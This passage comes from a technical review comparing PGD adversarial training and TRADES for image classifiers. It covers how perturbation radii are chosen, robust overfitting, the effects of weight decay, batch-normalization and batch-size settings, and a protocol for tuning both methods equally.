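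Papers also often justify a radius by saying that nobody would notice the change. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) call the usual choice arbitrary for this reason and cite experiments in which changes within common radii were visible. On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 lets an attacker turn a black background pixel 30% gray, which anyone can see.

Robust accuracy requires only that no allowed change alters the correct answer, so visibility is arguably the wrong test for a radius. If a digit is obviously smudged but still obviously a 3, a classifier should still answer 3. Two lines of research give conflicting evidence on whether the usual radii are small enough to preserve the correct answer.

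### The distance between classes

Yang and colleagues measured how far apart images of different classes are. They call a dataset $r$-separated if any two images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Balls of radius $r$ around images from different classes then don't overlap.

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" proves that if images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart across the whole data distribution, some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to $r$. This classifier computes the distance from an input to the nearest point of each class and picks the closest class. An unmodified image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. An attack of size $r$ can change each of these distances by at most $r$, so the image remains within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from every other. The classifier's answer therefore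 stays correct, apart from a possible tie at exactly $r$.

Yang and colleagues measured the L∞ distance between the closest images with different labels in four datasets to see which radii real images allow. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. The last column shows half the smaller distance, which is the largest $r$ that the data would permit.

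| Dataset | Typical radius | Closest pair, both in training set | Closest pair, test and training | Largest $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images (three of 73,257 images in SVHN).

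Every typical radius in the table is below the largest $r$, though for SVHN the largest $r$ is only 1.5 times the typical radius. The larger conventional radii are also small enough, since 0.3 on MNIST is below 0.37, and 4/255 (about 0.016) on ImageNet is far below 0.090. A radius of 0.4 on MNIST would be too large for the closest pairs.

CIFAR-10 images with different labels are far enough apart for the radius, unlike the alternately labelled points in Zhang and colleagues' example. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy is not inherent in such data, and they attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the training methods. In their experiments, both PGD-AT and TRADES had large gaps between training and test accuracy, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES.

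However, the theorem is limited in practice because its classifier depends on every image that each class could produce, whereas a network learns from a sample. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not guarantee perfect results on the full distribution, but they expect very close pairs to be rare because the test sets contain none.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) raises a different problem, which is that an image can be far from all other classes and still be farther from the rest of its own class. For example, a test photograph of a cat might be 0.30 from the nearest training cat and 0.25 from the nearest training dog. Those distances are consistent with the separation that Yang and colleagues found, but a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would call the cat a dog. Separation therefore shows that a correct boundary can exist, but gives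 little indication of how hard it is to find from the training images.

The distance between classes also does not reliably predict how robust adversarial training will make a model. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared modified versions of MNIST. Robust accuracy tended to rise with this distance, but it differed between some versions with the same distance.

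Researchers still use the measurements to justify small radii. In *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, Li and Li (2024) cite the measurements to support a theoretical model in which the radius is much smaller than the distance between classes.

### Changes that alter the true class

The table gives distances between images in a dataset. An attacker can also make images that no dataset contains, and a person may see some of these as belonging to another class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched for such images.

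An invariance adversarial example is an input changed within the radius so that people see another class but the model's prediction stays the same. A standard robustness test counts that unchanged prediction as a success.

For each of 100 MNIST test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted digits of other classes and picked the one closest to the original as a pattern for the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labeled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on the same new label. The success rates were:

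| Method | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 21% | 37% |
| By hand | 26% | 88% |

The evaluators did not relabel any of the unmodified digits in this way.

A classifier that always agreed with these evaluators would change its answer on every successful example, which a standard test counts as an error. On the digits altered by hand, its robust accuracy could not exceed 74% at radius 0.3 or 12% at radius 0.4. A model can score higher than this only by ignoring some real changes of class.

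Tramèr and colleagues found this in a model mathematically guaranteed to have at least 87% robust accuracy on the MNIST test set at radius 0.4. On the digits altered by hand, its labels matched the human evaluators' labels only 12% of the time. The guarantee is mathematically correct, but the accuracy it covers is measured against the original labels.

The MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3 had the same weakness. Its labels matched the evaluators' on none of the digits whose class had changed at that radius, while the labels from a ResNet-18 without adversarial training matched on 33%. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4, agreement with people's labels fell as the radius grew. Even models robust only to changes below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones. Training on rotated and shifted digits helped, but models trained at large radii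 still did worse than an undefended network.

A smaller radius reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because pixel distance doesn't match what people see. In one example, an L2 change of length 19 replaces a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch easy to recognize. A model trained with a radius below 19 may still fail on harmless changes of that length, and a radius of 19 or more trains the model to classify the pineapple picture as a goldfinch. A distance that always agreed with human judgment would avoid this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself, since a nearest-neighbor classifier using it would make no errors.

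The measured class distances do not contradict these results. MNIST digits are centered, upright and almost purely black and white, so even a much larger collection might not include the gray, ambiguous digits from this experiment. The distance between the closest pair in a dataset is only an upper limit on how far an image is from the nearest image of another class.

The evidence is thinner for color photographs, and the human study covers only MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labeling CIFAR-10 images and changes of 32/255 could blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 could make a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. Class distance alone would permit a radius of 27/255 on CIFAR-10, which is larger than the 25/255 changes that reliably fooled people.

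The standard radius of 8/255 is about a third of the smallest of these CIFAR-10 changes, so the objection applies much more strongly to 0.3 on MNIST, or to claims of robustness at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, than to the usual CIFAR-10 comparisons. A few ambiguous photographs might still change class at 8/255, in which case even a perfect model would score below 100%.

### Why the training radius may differ from the target

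The obvious training radius is the target radius, because the min-max objective then matches the test. If training reached the true minimum over the full data distribution, there would be little reason to use any other radius. Real training uses a finite sample and an approximate attack, so a different radius may work better.

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) describes how the radius changes the training objective. At radius 0, the objective reduces to that of ordinary training. At a very large radius, every input is within the radius of every training image, and the best classifier predicts the most frequent label for every input. Useful values are somewhere in between, and the radius has to be "known or tuned".

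They compare this with a definition that has no preset radius. A maximally robust classifier gets every training image right under all changes up to the largest possible size:

$$\arg\max_{f}\ \{\epsilon : y_i f(x_i+\delta) > 0 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here the labels are −1 and +1, and at least one classifier must be able to fit all the training data. For linear classifiers, the solution is the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point.

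A made-up example shows how the training radius affects which classifier the objective favors. There are two training points, (4, 1) with label +1 and (−4, −1) with label −1. A linear classifier multiplies the two inputs by weights $w$ and adds the results. Under an L∞ limit of ε, the worst change lowers the score for the correct label by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the worst-case scores are:

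| Weights | Largest change withstood | Radius 2 | Radius 3 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | just under 4 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | just under 2.5 | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| (0, 0) | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a training radius of 2, the first two classifiers both withstand every allowed change. Multiplying either one's weights by a large number drives its adversarial loss towards zero, so the objective gives no lasting reason to prefer the more robust one. At radius 3, the weights (1, 1) fail and (1, 0) still works. Other weights, such as (1, 0.1), also work, and the choices that work narrow to the most robust classifier only as the radius approaches 4. At radius 5, every nonzero choice has a negative worst-case score, and the loss is lowest when both weights are zero, which makes the classifier give the same output for every input.

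Even with the right radius, training may not minimize the number of errors. Faghri and colleagues point out that the objective averages the loss over the images, so an error on one image can be offset by higher confidence on the others. For example, the loss on each of ten images might be the logistic loss $\ln(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the worst-case score for the correct label. A model with $s = 0.1$ on every image makes no errors and has a total loss of 6.4. A model with $s = 3$ on nine images and $s = -5$ on the tenth gets one image wrong but has a total loss of only 5.4. If these were the only options, training would lead to the second model. This can happen only when no available model brings the loss close to zero.

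"Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias" shows that, for linear models on separable data, the choice of optimizer can replace adversarial training. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the classifier that is most robust under L2, and coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, approaches the one that is most robust under L∞. Neither method requires choosing a radius. These results do not cover the networks ordinarily used on CIFAR-10. The paper's CIFAR-10 experiments test how attacks restricted to particular image frequencies affect published robust models.

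For deep networks, the reasons to train at a larger radius than the test radius are practical. Robust accuracy is usually lower on test images than on training images, so a network that just withstands 8/255 on its training images will often fail at 8/255 on new ones. The attack used in training is also weaker than the attack in a good test. A larger training radius can partly compensate for both, although Gowal and colleagues found that an increase of 10 to 20% helped PGD-AT but not TRADES.

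Training with a radius below the target usually preserves more clean accuracy. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of methods that deliberately weaken the training attack with smaller perturbation limits or fewer steps. These methods lose some robustness at the target radius, so a comparison has to report both clean accuracy and robust accuracy at that radius.

### A scan of training radii

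Li and colleagues trained models at several radii and tested them all at a radius of 8/255. They used CIFAR-10 and a variant of ResNet-18, and made the adversarial training examples with a single gradient step. Single-step training is fast but prone to a failure in which accuracy against PGD falls to zero within one epoch, a full pass through the training set.

Their method, Sub-AT, prevents this by restricting the directions in which the weights can move. It first runs ordinary adversarial training, saving the weights twice per epoch. From these saved weights it computes the main directions in which the weights moved (80 by default for single-step training on CIFAR-10). It then returns to the initial weights and trains again, changing them only along those directions.

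With the sudden failures gone, Li and colleagues could try training radii from 8/255 to 20/255. They used held-out training images to select the best checkpoint of each run, then attacked it with 20-step PGD. Training at 16/255, twice the target radius, gave the best result against attacks at 8/255. Performance declined at larger radii, which they attribute to the perturbations destroying useful information in the training images.

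They also ran stronger attacks on some of the models. The first three rows below use directions from a single-step run, and the next three from a PGD run. All figures are percentages for the selected checkpoints.

| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step Sub-AT | 8/255 | 82.36 | 48.22 | 44.20 |
| Single-step Sub-AT | 12/255 | 80.74 | 50.38 | 45.84 |
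| Single-step Sub-AT | 16/255 | 78.64 | 51.46 | 46.11 |
| 10-step Sub-AT | 8/255 | 80.46 | 52.48 | 48.37 |
| Single-step Sub-AT | 12/255 | 81.02 | 53.32 | 48.58 |
| Single-step Sub-AT | 16/255 | 79.63 | 54.17 | 49.14 |
| Ordinary PGD-AT | 8/255 | 80.50 | 50.79 | 47.29 |

In the first three rows, doubling the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 adds 3.2 points under PGD but only 1.9 under AutoAttack, and lowers clean accuracy by 3.7 points. Going from 8/255 to 12/255 gains 1.6 of those 1.9 points and loses about the same in clean accuracy. Going on to 16/255 gains another 0.3 and loses 2.1. Li and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 0.45 points over five runs, so the last gain could easily be chance. Someone who cared about both accuracies would probably choose 12/255, even though 16/255 scored best in the scan.

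The value of 16/255 also depends on this training method. The step size was always 1.25 times the radius, so each increase in radius also lengthened the training attack's step. A single step often misses the worst change, and a large radius may compensate for that. Ordinary PGD-AT has a stronger inner search, which may be one reason Gowal and colleagues found a much smaller increase useful. The scan's more general result is that the best training radius can be well away from the target.

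### A radius for each image

A training radius of 8/255 may be too large for a picture of a cat that already looks rather like a dog, while a much larger radius could work for a clear picture. Several methods therefore give each training image its own radius.

In *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019), Balaji and colleagues adjust each image's radius during training. *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs* (2023) describes the rule: after each epoch, an image's radius grows by a constant factor if the attack at the current radius failed and shrinks by a constant factor if it succeeded. The radius thus tracks the distance from the image to the decision boundary. Images that ended up with small radii were often ambiguous and had close neighbors in another class. Balaji and colleagues report a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than any they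 obtained with standard adversarial training.

Ding and colleagues aim at the boundary more directly. Their method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), defines the margin $d(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify $x$. It minimizes

$$\sum_{\text{correct}} \max\big(0,\ d_{\max} - d(x_i)\big) + \gamma \sum_{\text{wrong}} \mathrm{CE}\big(y_j, f(x_j)\big).$$

Images that the network misclassifies contribute ordinary cross-entropy to the loss, with weight γ (written β in the paper, but unrelated to the β in TRADES). Correctly classified images contribute until their margin reaches the preset limit $d_{\max}$.

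The margin has no simple formula, so the method can't differentiate it in the usual way. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the nearest misclassified point increases the margin under suitable conditions. A PGD-based search approximates that point. If the boundary is 5/255 from an image, training on the image perturbed by that distance might push the boundary out to 6/255, and the next update would then use that radius.

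A fixed radius of 8/255 would place the training example for the same image well beyond the boundary, but the example for an image with a margin of 12/255 would fall short of it. Ding and colleagues show that training at a fixed radius maximizes an upper bound on the margin in one case and a lower bound in the other, while MMA maximizes the margin directly.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, MMA had higher robust accuracy than fixed-radius training when averaged over a range of attack sizes. It also matched the best fixed-radius models without a careful search for the radius, and it was not very sensitive to its own settings.

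According to *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024), MMA failed to improve on standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Weak attacks may have inflated the earlier results. MMA's objective is also a poor match for a test at one radius. Three images with margins of 9/255 each all withstand an attack at 8/255. If their margins are 5/255, 12/255 and 14/255, the average margin is higher, but one image fails.

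*Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* proposes setting each image's radius with a preset formula, which avoids the extra search. The formula gives much larger perturbations to images that are already hard to attack, whereas MMA and the method of Balaji and colleagues are meant to keep each perturbed image near the decision boundary.

A single radius is the safer starting point for comparing PGD-AT and TRADES. If one method had per-image radii and the other didn't, any difference in robust accuracy could come from the radii rather than the losses.

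### A procedure for choosing both radii

The target comes first, because a scan of training radii has no meaning without a fixed test.

1. Describe the attacker and choose the norm and target radius to match. If the purpose is to compare with published CIFAR-10 results, use exactly 8/255 for L∞ and state it as a fraction. For a new task, alter some images on purpose to resemble another class within the radius and ask people to label them. Random noise is not a sufficient check, since it can look harmless at sizes where a deliberate change replaces the object. If people often switch labels, the radius is too large.

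2. Set aside part of the training set for validation. Li and colleagues used a tenth, which is 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. Near 50% robust accuracy, the standard error from sampling 5,000 images is about 0.7 points, so small differences between radii need repeated runs.

3. Train each method at several radii around the target. For a target of 8/255, a first scan might use 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12. Scan separately for PGD-AT and TRADES, and for TRADES try more than one β at each radius, because both settings affect the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

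4. Check that the training attack can cover the larger region. PGD-AT starts from a random point, which may be at the opposite edge from the worst change. Ten steps of 2/255 cover a distance of 20/255, enough to cross the whole region at radius 10/255 but not at 12/255. Larger radii need more steps or longer ones. Record the change, since it also alters the strength of the attack.

5. Attack every model on the validation set at the target radius, whatever radius it was trained with, and include an attack that does not rely on cross-entropy. Choose by a rule set in advance, such as the highest robust accuracy among models that keep at least 80% clean accuracy. Discard any run that has collapsed to a constant classifier.

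6. Run the chosen models on the test set once, at the target radius. Report the training radius next to the target, along with the clean accuracy. If the best value was the largest or smallest in the scan, extend the scan on the validation set before running this test.

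## Giving both methods the same tuning

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.6% robust accuracy for TRADES on CIFAR-10, 9.6 points ahead of PGD-AT. A year later, in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) got 57.7% from PGD-AT under the same 20-step attack (100 minus their reported error rate). They kept the PGD-AT loss, and their main change was to use the network from the best epoch instead of the last one.

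Much of the original margin therefore came from how each group trained its network. A fair comparison gives both methods the same values for the settings they share, or an equal search over those settings. It also gives both an equal search over the settings specific to each method.

### Where the 9.6 points came from

The public TRADES code already stops early. It lowers the learning rate at epoch 75 and ends one epoch later, although Zhang and colleagues describe 100 epochs in their paper. When Rice and colleagues repeated the run for all 100, the network saved just after the first learning-rate cut still had the best robust test accuracy. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues trained their PGD-AT network for 200 epochs without early stopping, according to the settings collected in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020).

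Zhang and colleagues trained their own PGD-AT network, but they report its robustness only against transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the changes on a different network. When the changes came from an undefended network, TRADES scored 87.60% and PGD-AT 84.39%. That TRADES network must be the one with β = 1, because 87.60% is higher than the clean accuracy of the β = 6 network. On clean images, the TRADES network scored 88.64% and the PGD-AT network 85.49%, so almost all of the gap under attack already existed without an attack.

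Rice and colleagues also ran the TRADES code on the 200-epoch schedule they used for PGD-AT. TRADES reached 55.9% robust accuracy at its best epoch and fell to 49.4% by the end. With both methods at their best epoch, PGD-AT led by 1.8 points, and it led by the same amount (56.8% to 55.0%) under a slightly stronger PGD attack that Rice and colleagues wrote.

That is weak evidence that PGD-AT is better. Rice and colleagues picked the best epochs on the test set. They also describe their network as the WRN-28-10 used by Zhang and colleagues, who report using WRN-34-10, so the networks may have differed. The weight decay probably differed too, since the TRADES code uses 2×10⁻⁴ and Rice and colleagues trained PGD-AT with 5×10⁻⁴. That difference alone can account for more than 1.8 points.

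### Robust overfitting

In the PGD-AT run on CIFAR-10, the learning rate fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 of 200. Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end, while accuracy on the attacked training images kept rising. Rice and colleagues found this pattern, called robust overfitting, on every dataset they tried, including CIFAR-100. The table gives accuracies in percent.

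| Dataset and method | Radius | Best robust | Final robust | Clean at best epoch | Clean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | L∞, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | L∞, 8/255 | 55.0 | 49.4 | 84.1 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | L2, 128/255 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | L∞, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| SVHN, PGD-AT | L∞, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
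| ImageNet, PGD-AT | L∞, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a public network, and its accuracy fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch. In all the other rows, clean accuracy rose slightly while robust accuracy fell. Someone who watched only clean accuracy would see nothing wrong and keep the model from the last epoch, as people normally do in standard training, where test accuracy usually keeps improving.

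Robust overfitting is a different problem from the single-step failure described earlier, in which accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero. A stronger attack on the training images exposes the single-step failure. Robust overfitting doesn't show on the training images, but it lowers test accuracy against the same attack that the network trained on.

One way to avoid choosing a checkpoint (the saved weights) on the test set is to hold out some training images, attack them after each epoch and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. Rice and colleagues did this with 1,000 held-out images and a variant of ResNet-18. The checkpoint they chose had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. Choosing on the test set therefore added only 0.2 points in this run, but they did not repeat the check on the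 wide network that reached 57.7%.

Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline, and their best checkpoints were all worse than those from schedules with sudden cuts. On the ResNet-18 variant, starting at a learning rate of 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowered the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 49.0%, while using a rate of 0.006 instead of 0.01 after the cut raised it to 54.0%.

Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting. Cutout, which masks a square of each training image, ended at 51.2% robust accuracy, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, ended at 50.9%. Both are below the 53.1% from early stopping alone. Only extra unlabeled images clearly helped, raising robust accuracy to 59.8% at the best checkpoint. Even then, it varied so much between epochs that the choice of checkpoint still mattered.

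A short schedule can hide the problem because it acts as unintended early stopping. On the ResNet-18 variant, TRADES showed no decline with the 100-epoch TRADES schedule but did decline with the 200-epoch schedule. Two papers that both report "the final model" may therefore have stopped at very different points in training.

### The settings in 21 papers

Rice and colleagues' PGD-AT network was more robust than the original even without early stopping. Pang and colleagues took this as a sign that something else differed, and went through the papers and code of 21 adversarial training methods for CIFAR-10.

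| Setting | Values in the 21 papers |
|---|---|
| Highest learning rate | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Epochs | 30 to 300 |
| Batch size | 32 to 256 |
| Weight decay | 1×10⁻⁴ in 4 papers, 2×10⁻⁴ in 9, 5×10⁻⁴ in 8 |
| Early stopping of training | 2 papers |

Few readers would notice these differences, because papers name the network prominently but often leave the other training settings to an appendix or the code. A new method trained with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ can beat an old one trained with 2×10⁻⁴ because of the weight decay rather than the new idea.

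Pang and colleagues started from one PGD-AT recipe and changed one setting at a time to measure its effect. The recipe uses a batch size of 128, a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ and 110 epochs, with learning rate cuts at epochs 100 and 105. They trained and tested at a radius of 8/255 and reported the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every update, which discourages the network from relying on large ones. On WRN-34-10, Pang and colleagues got these results for PGD-AT, in percent:

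| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |

Changing the weight decay raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.8 points but hardly affects clean accuracy, so a researcher who tuned it on clean accuracy could easily choose the wrong value.

Networks with low weight decay learn faster at first but overfit sooner, so robust overfitting alone might explain the gap. To test this, Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate at epochs 40 and 45 for the two lower weight decay values, just before overfitting set in. Clean accuracy reached the same level as with 5×10⁻⁴, but robust accuracy was still lower, so early stopping does not replace choosing the right weight decay.

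Raising weight decay above 5×10⁻⁴ seems to help much less. Rice and colleagues tried values from there upwards, and the best checkpoint of their best run had 53.6% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the standard setting.

The size of the effect also depends on the method. When Pang and colleagues raised weight decay from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ on WRN-34-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 3.5 points for PGD-AT and 2.9 for TRADES. It rose by 1.4 points for FreeAT and 1.1 for FastAT, two forms of adversarial training that need less compute. These unequal gains show that making the same change to every method's settings can alter the accuracy gap between them.

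### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance. In training mode, it computes these from the current batch and updates a running average of each, which the finished network uses at test time. In evaluation mode, it uses the running averages without updating them.

Batch normalization's mode matters during the attack that makes the training examples. In training mode, the partly perturbed images from all ten PGD steps enter the running average, so it no longer describes either clean images or finished adversarial ones. The TRADES code switches to evaluation mode for the attack, whereas Mądry et al. and Rice et al. stayed in training mode.

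Pang and colleagues compared the two batch-normalization modes with PGD-AT on six networks. Evaluation mode raised clean accuracy on all six, by 0.9 to 1.9 points, and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by between −0.3 and +0.2 points. They recommend evaluation mode. For a comparison, the main requirement is that both methods use the same mode. If only TRADES uses evaluation mode, it gains about a point of clean accuracy that does not come from its loss.

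### Schedule, batch size and label smoothing

Some settings have little effect. Pang and colleagues gradually raised the learning rate over the first 10 to 20 epochs, and separately did the same with the training radius. Neither changed accuracy under AutoAttack by more than half a percentage point on ResNet-18 or WRN-34-10.

One way to weaken the training attack is to stop it on each image soon after it succeeds, with a tolerance that grows during training. On ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy by 4.0 points and lowered accuracy under 10-step PGD by only 0.9 points. But 10-step PGD understated the loss in robustness, which was 1.9 points under AutoAttack.

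Batch size matters if the learning rate stays fixed. The table gives percent accuracy under 10-step PGD for PGD-AT on WRN-34-10. For the last column, Pang and colleagues scaled the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

| Batch size | Learning rate 0.1 | Scaled learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 54.69 | 54.86 |
| 128 | 56.60 | 56.60 |
| 256 | 52.90 | 56.09 |
| 512 | 50.17 | 55.49 |

Batch size can unintentionally bias a comparison with TRADES. Because TRADES needs more memory, someone with a small graphics card might halve its batch size from 128 to 64 and leave PGD-AT's at 128. The same reduction lowered PGD-AT's score by 1.7 to 1.9 points. TRADES could well lose a similar amount, and the drop would look like a weakness of the method.

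Label smoothing moves some of the label's probability from the correct class to the others. Moderate smoothing of 0.1 to 0.2 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.3 to 0.8 points and left clean accuracy about the same. Pang and colleagues advise testing carefully when using label smoothing, because it can also cause gradient masking.

The choice of optimizer had a much bigger effect. Replacing stochastic gradient descent with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.5% to 44.0% on ResNet-18 and from 52.2% to 46.5% on WRN-34-10. Adam was tested at only one initial learning rate, so tuning that rate might have narrowed the gap.

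### How unequal settings reverse the ranking

Pang and colleagues also retrained TRADES with different settings. On WRN-34-10 at 8/255, TRADES with its original weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ scored 51.54% under AutoAttack. PGD-AT with a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, which Rice and colleagues used, scored 52.19%. With those settings, PGD-AT looks slightly more robust.

With a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ for both methods, TRADES beat PGD-AT with a robust accuracy of about 53.8%, though its clean accuracy was about two points lower. If TRADES used this weight decay and PGD-AT kept the 2×10⁻⁴ of Mądry and colleagues, TRADES would lead by 5.1 points. All three comparisons use the same two losses and the same network.

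The results allow eight comparisons with matching weight decay and batch-normalization mode. WRN-34-20 is twice as wide as WRN-34-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Network | Weight decay | Mode | PGD-AT | TRADES | Robust lead of TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5×10⁻⁴ | training | 82.52 / 48.51 | 80.23 / 48.96 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-18 | 5×10⁻⁴ | evaluation | 83.48 / 48.75 | 81.45 / 49.06 | 0.31 |
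| WRN-34-10 | 2×10⁻⁴ | training | 86.14 / 48.72 | 84.50 / 50.94 | 2.22 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5×10⁻⁴ | training | 86.07 / 52.19 | 84.04 / 53.83 | 1.64 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5×10⁻⁴ | evaluation | 87.38 / 51.93 | 85.48 / 53.80 | 1.87 |
| WRN-34-20 | 2×10⁻⁴ | training | 86.73 / 49.03 | 84.50 / 51.18 | 2.15 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5×10⁻⁴ | training | 86.97 / 53.26 | 85.87 / 54.22 | 0.96 |
| WRN-34-20 | 5×10⁻⁴ | evaluation | 87.62 / 53.14 | 86.43 / 54.39 | 1.25 |

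In every row, TRADES is more robust, and PGD-AT's clean accuracy is 1.1 to 2.3 points higher. On ResNet-18, TRADES loses more than two points of clean accuracy and gains less than half a point of robust accuracy, a trade few users would want. On the wide networks, the loss and the gain are closer in size.

Chance probably doesn't explain the lead on WRN-34-10. Over five runs of TRADES in evaluation mode with 5×10⁻⁴, Pang and colleagues got a mean of 53.94% with a standard deviation of 0.10. But they don't report a β scan, so the lead could come from the choice of β = 6, which sets TRADES's trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. In the β scan by Zhang and colleagues, going from β = 2 to β = 3 raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points. A lower β might therefore have brought TRADES close to the PGD-AT result on both measures.

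The match may also be incomplete. Pang and colleagues say they trained all their models for 110 epochs. They also say their best TRADES model differs from the original only in weight decay, but the original code stops at epoch 76.

These scores from 2020 show how sensitive the results are to settings, but they are out of date as a guide to what robust classifiers can do. The network that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked in 2026 kept a robust accuracy of about 67%.

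### A protocol for equal tuning

Everything except the loss should start out the same for both methods: the network, training images, augmentation, optimizer, batch size, number of epochs, learning-rate schedule and batch-normalization mode. If one method uses weight averaging, the other should too. Running both from one program is safest because separate public codebases have their own defaults.

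Identical settings can still be unfair, because a weight decay or learning rate tuned for PGD-AT may not suit TRADES. It is better to tune the few settings with large effects separately for each method, searching the same values with the same number of runs.

Both methods need the same number of runs because chance inflates the best score more in a larger search. Suppose ten equally good models each have a validation score with random noise of 0.7 points, about the sampling error for 5,000 images. If the noise were independent, the best of the ten would appear 1.1 points better than it is. The real effect is smaller because all the models are scored on the same images, but comparing the best of ten runs with a single default run is still unfair. Scoring the chosen models once on the test set removes the false gain, although the larger search may still have found better settings.

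Checkpoints for both methods should also be chosen by the same rule, based on robust accuracy on held-out images under the same attack. The attack should not rely on cross-entropy alone, since that can favor TRADES. A short attack on the difference between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes takes little enough compute to run after every epoch.

TRADES has a parameter, β, that PGD-AT lacks. If a researcher tries five values of β and trains PGD-AT once, TRADES gets five chances at a good balance between clean and robust accuracy. The nearest equivalent for PGD-AT is the training radius, which also changes this balance. The researcher can tune the radius for PGD-AT and keep TRADES at the target radius, which probably lowers its accuracy little, given the results of Gowal and colleagues. If the researcher also tunes the radius for TRADES, PGD-AT should get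 the same number of extra runs.

Each scan produces a set of points, each with a clean and a robust accuracy, and the comparison should use the whole set. Suppose a PGD-AT network has 85.5% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy (made-up numbers), with the same network and attack as in the ResNet-18 scan by Zhang and colleagues. In that scan, TRADES with β = 5 had 81.72% clean and 50.64% robust accuracy, so it would appear to be 3.6 points more robust. But the scan also has a point at 87.01% and 44.68% for β = 1, and one at 85.22% and 48.22% for β = 2. Linear interpolation between these two points gives TRADES about 47.7% robust accuracy at 85.5% clean accuracy, a lead of 0.7 points.

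If one method's curve is higher throughout, that method is better in the range tested. If the curves cross, which method is better depends on how much clean accuracy the user can give up. A single pair of scores isn't enough to tell either case from a difference in β.

### A small search and its cost

A modest search on CIFAR-10 at a target radius of 8/255 could look like this, with 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation.

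| | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 5×10⁻⁴, 1×10⁻³ | 5×10⁻⁴, 1×10⁻³ |
| Training radius | 6, 8, 9, 10, 12 (/255) | 8/255 |
| β | none | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 |
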